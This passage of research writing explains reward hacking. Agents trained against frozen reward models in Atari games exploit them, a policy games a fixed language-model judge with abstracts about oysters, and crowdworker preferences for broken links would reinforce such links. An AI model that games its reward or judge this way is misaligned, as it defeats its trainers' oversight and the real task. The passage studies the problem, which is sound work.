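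Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model had kept learning. The reward model's scores rose while the game scores collapsed. When the annotator kept comparing new clips, those that showed agents exploiting the reward model lost, and the reward model learned to penalize that behavior. Performance still dropped at times, especially with noisy labels, but the drops didn't last.

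A policy can exploit a language model that serves as a fixed judge, just as it can exploit a frozen reward model. Bou and colleagues found this when their policy settled on abstracts about oysters. Collecting new judgments helps only if the judge can recognize the exploit. In Atari, the annotator could see a bad outcome on the screen. But the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF often preferred responses with broken web links, so more comparisons from them would have taught the model to include more of these links.
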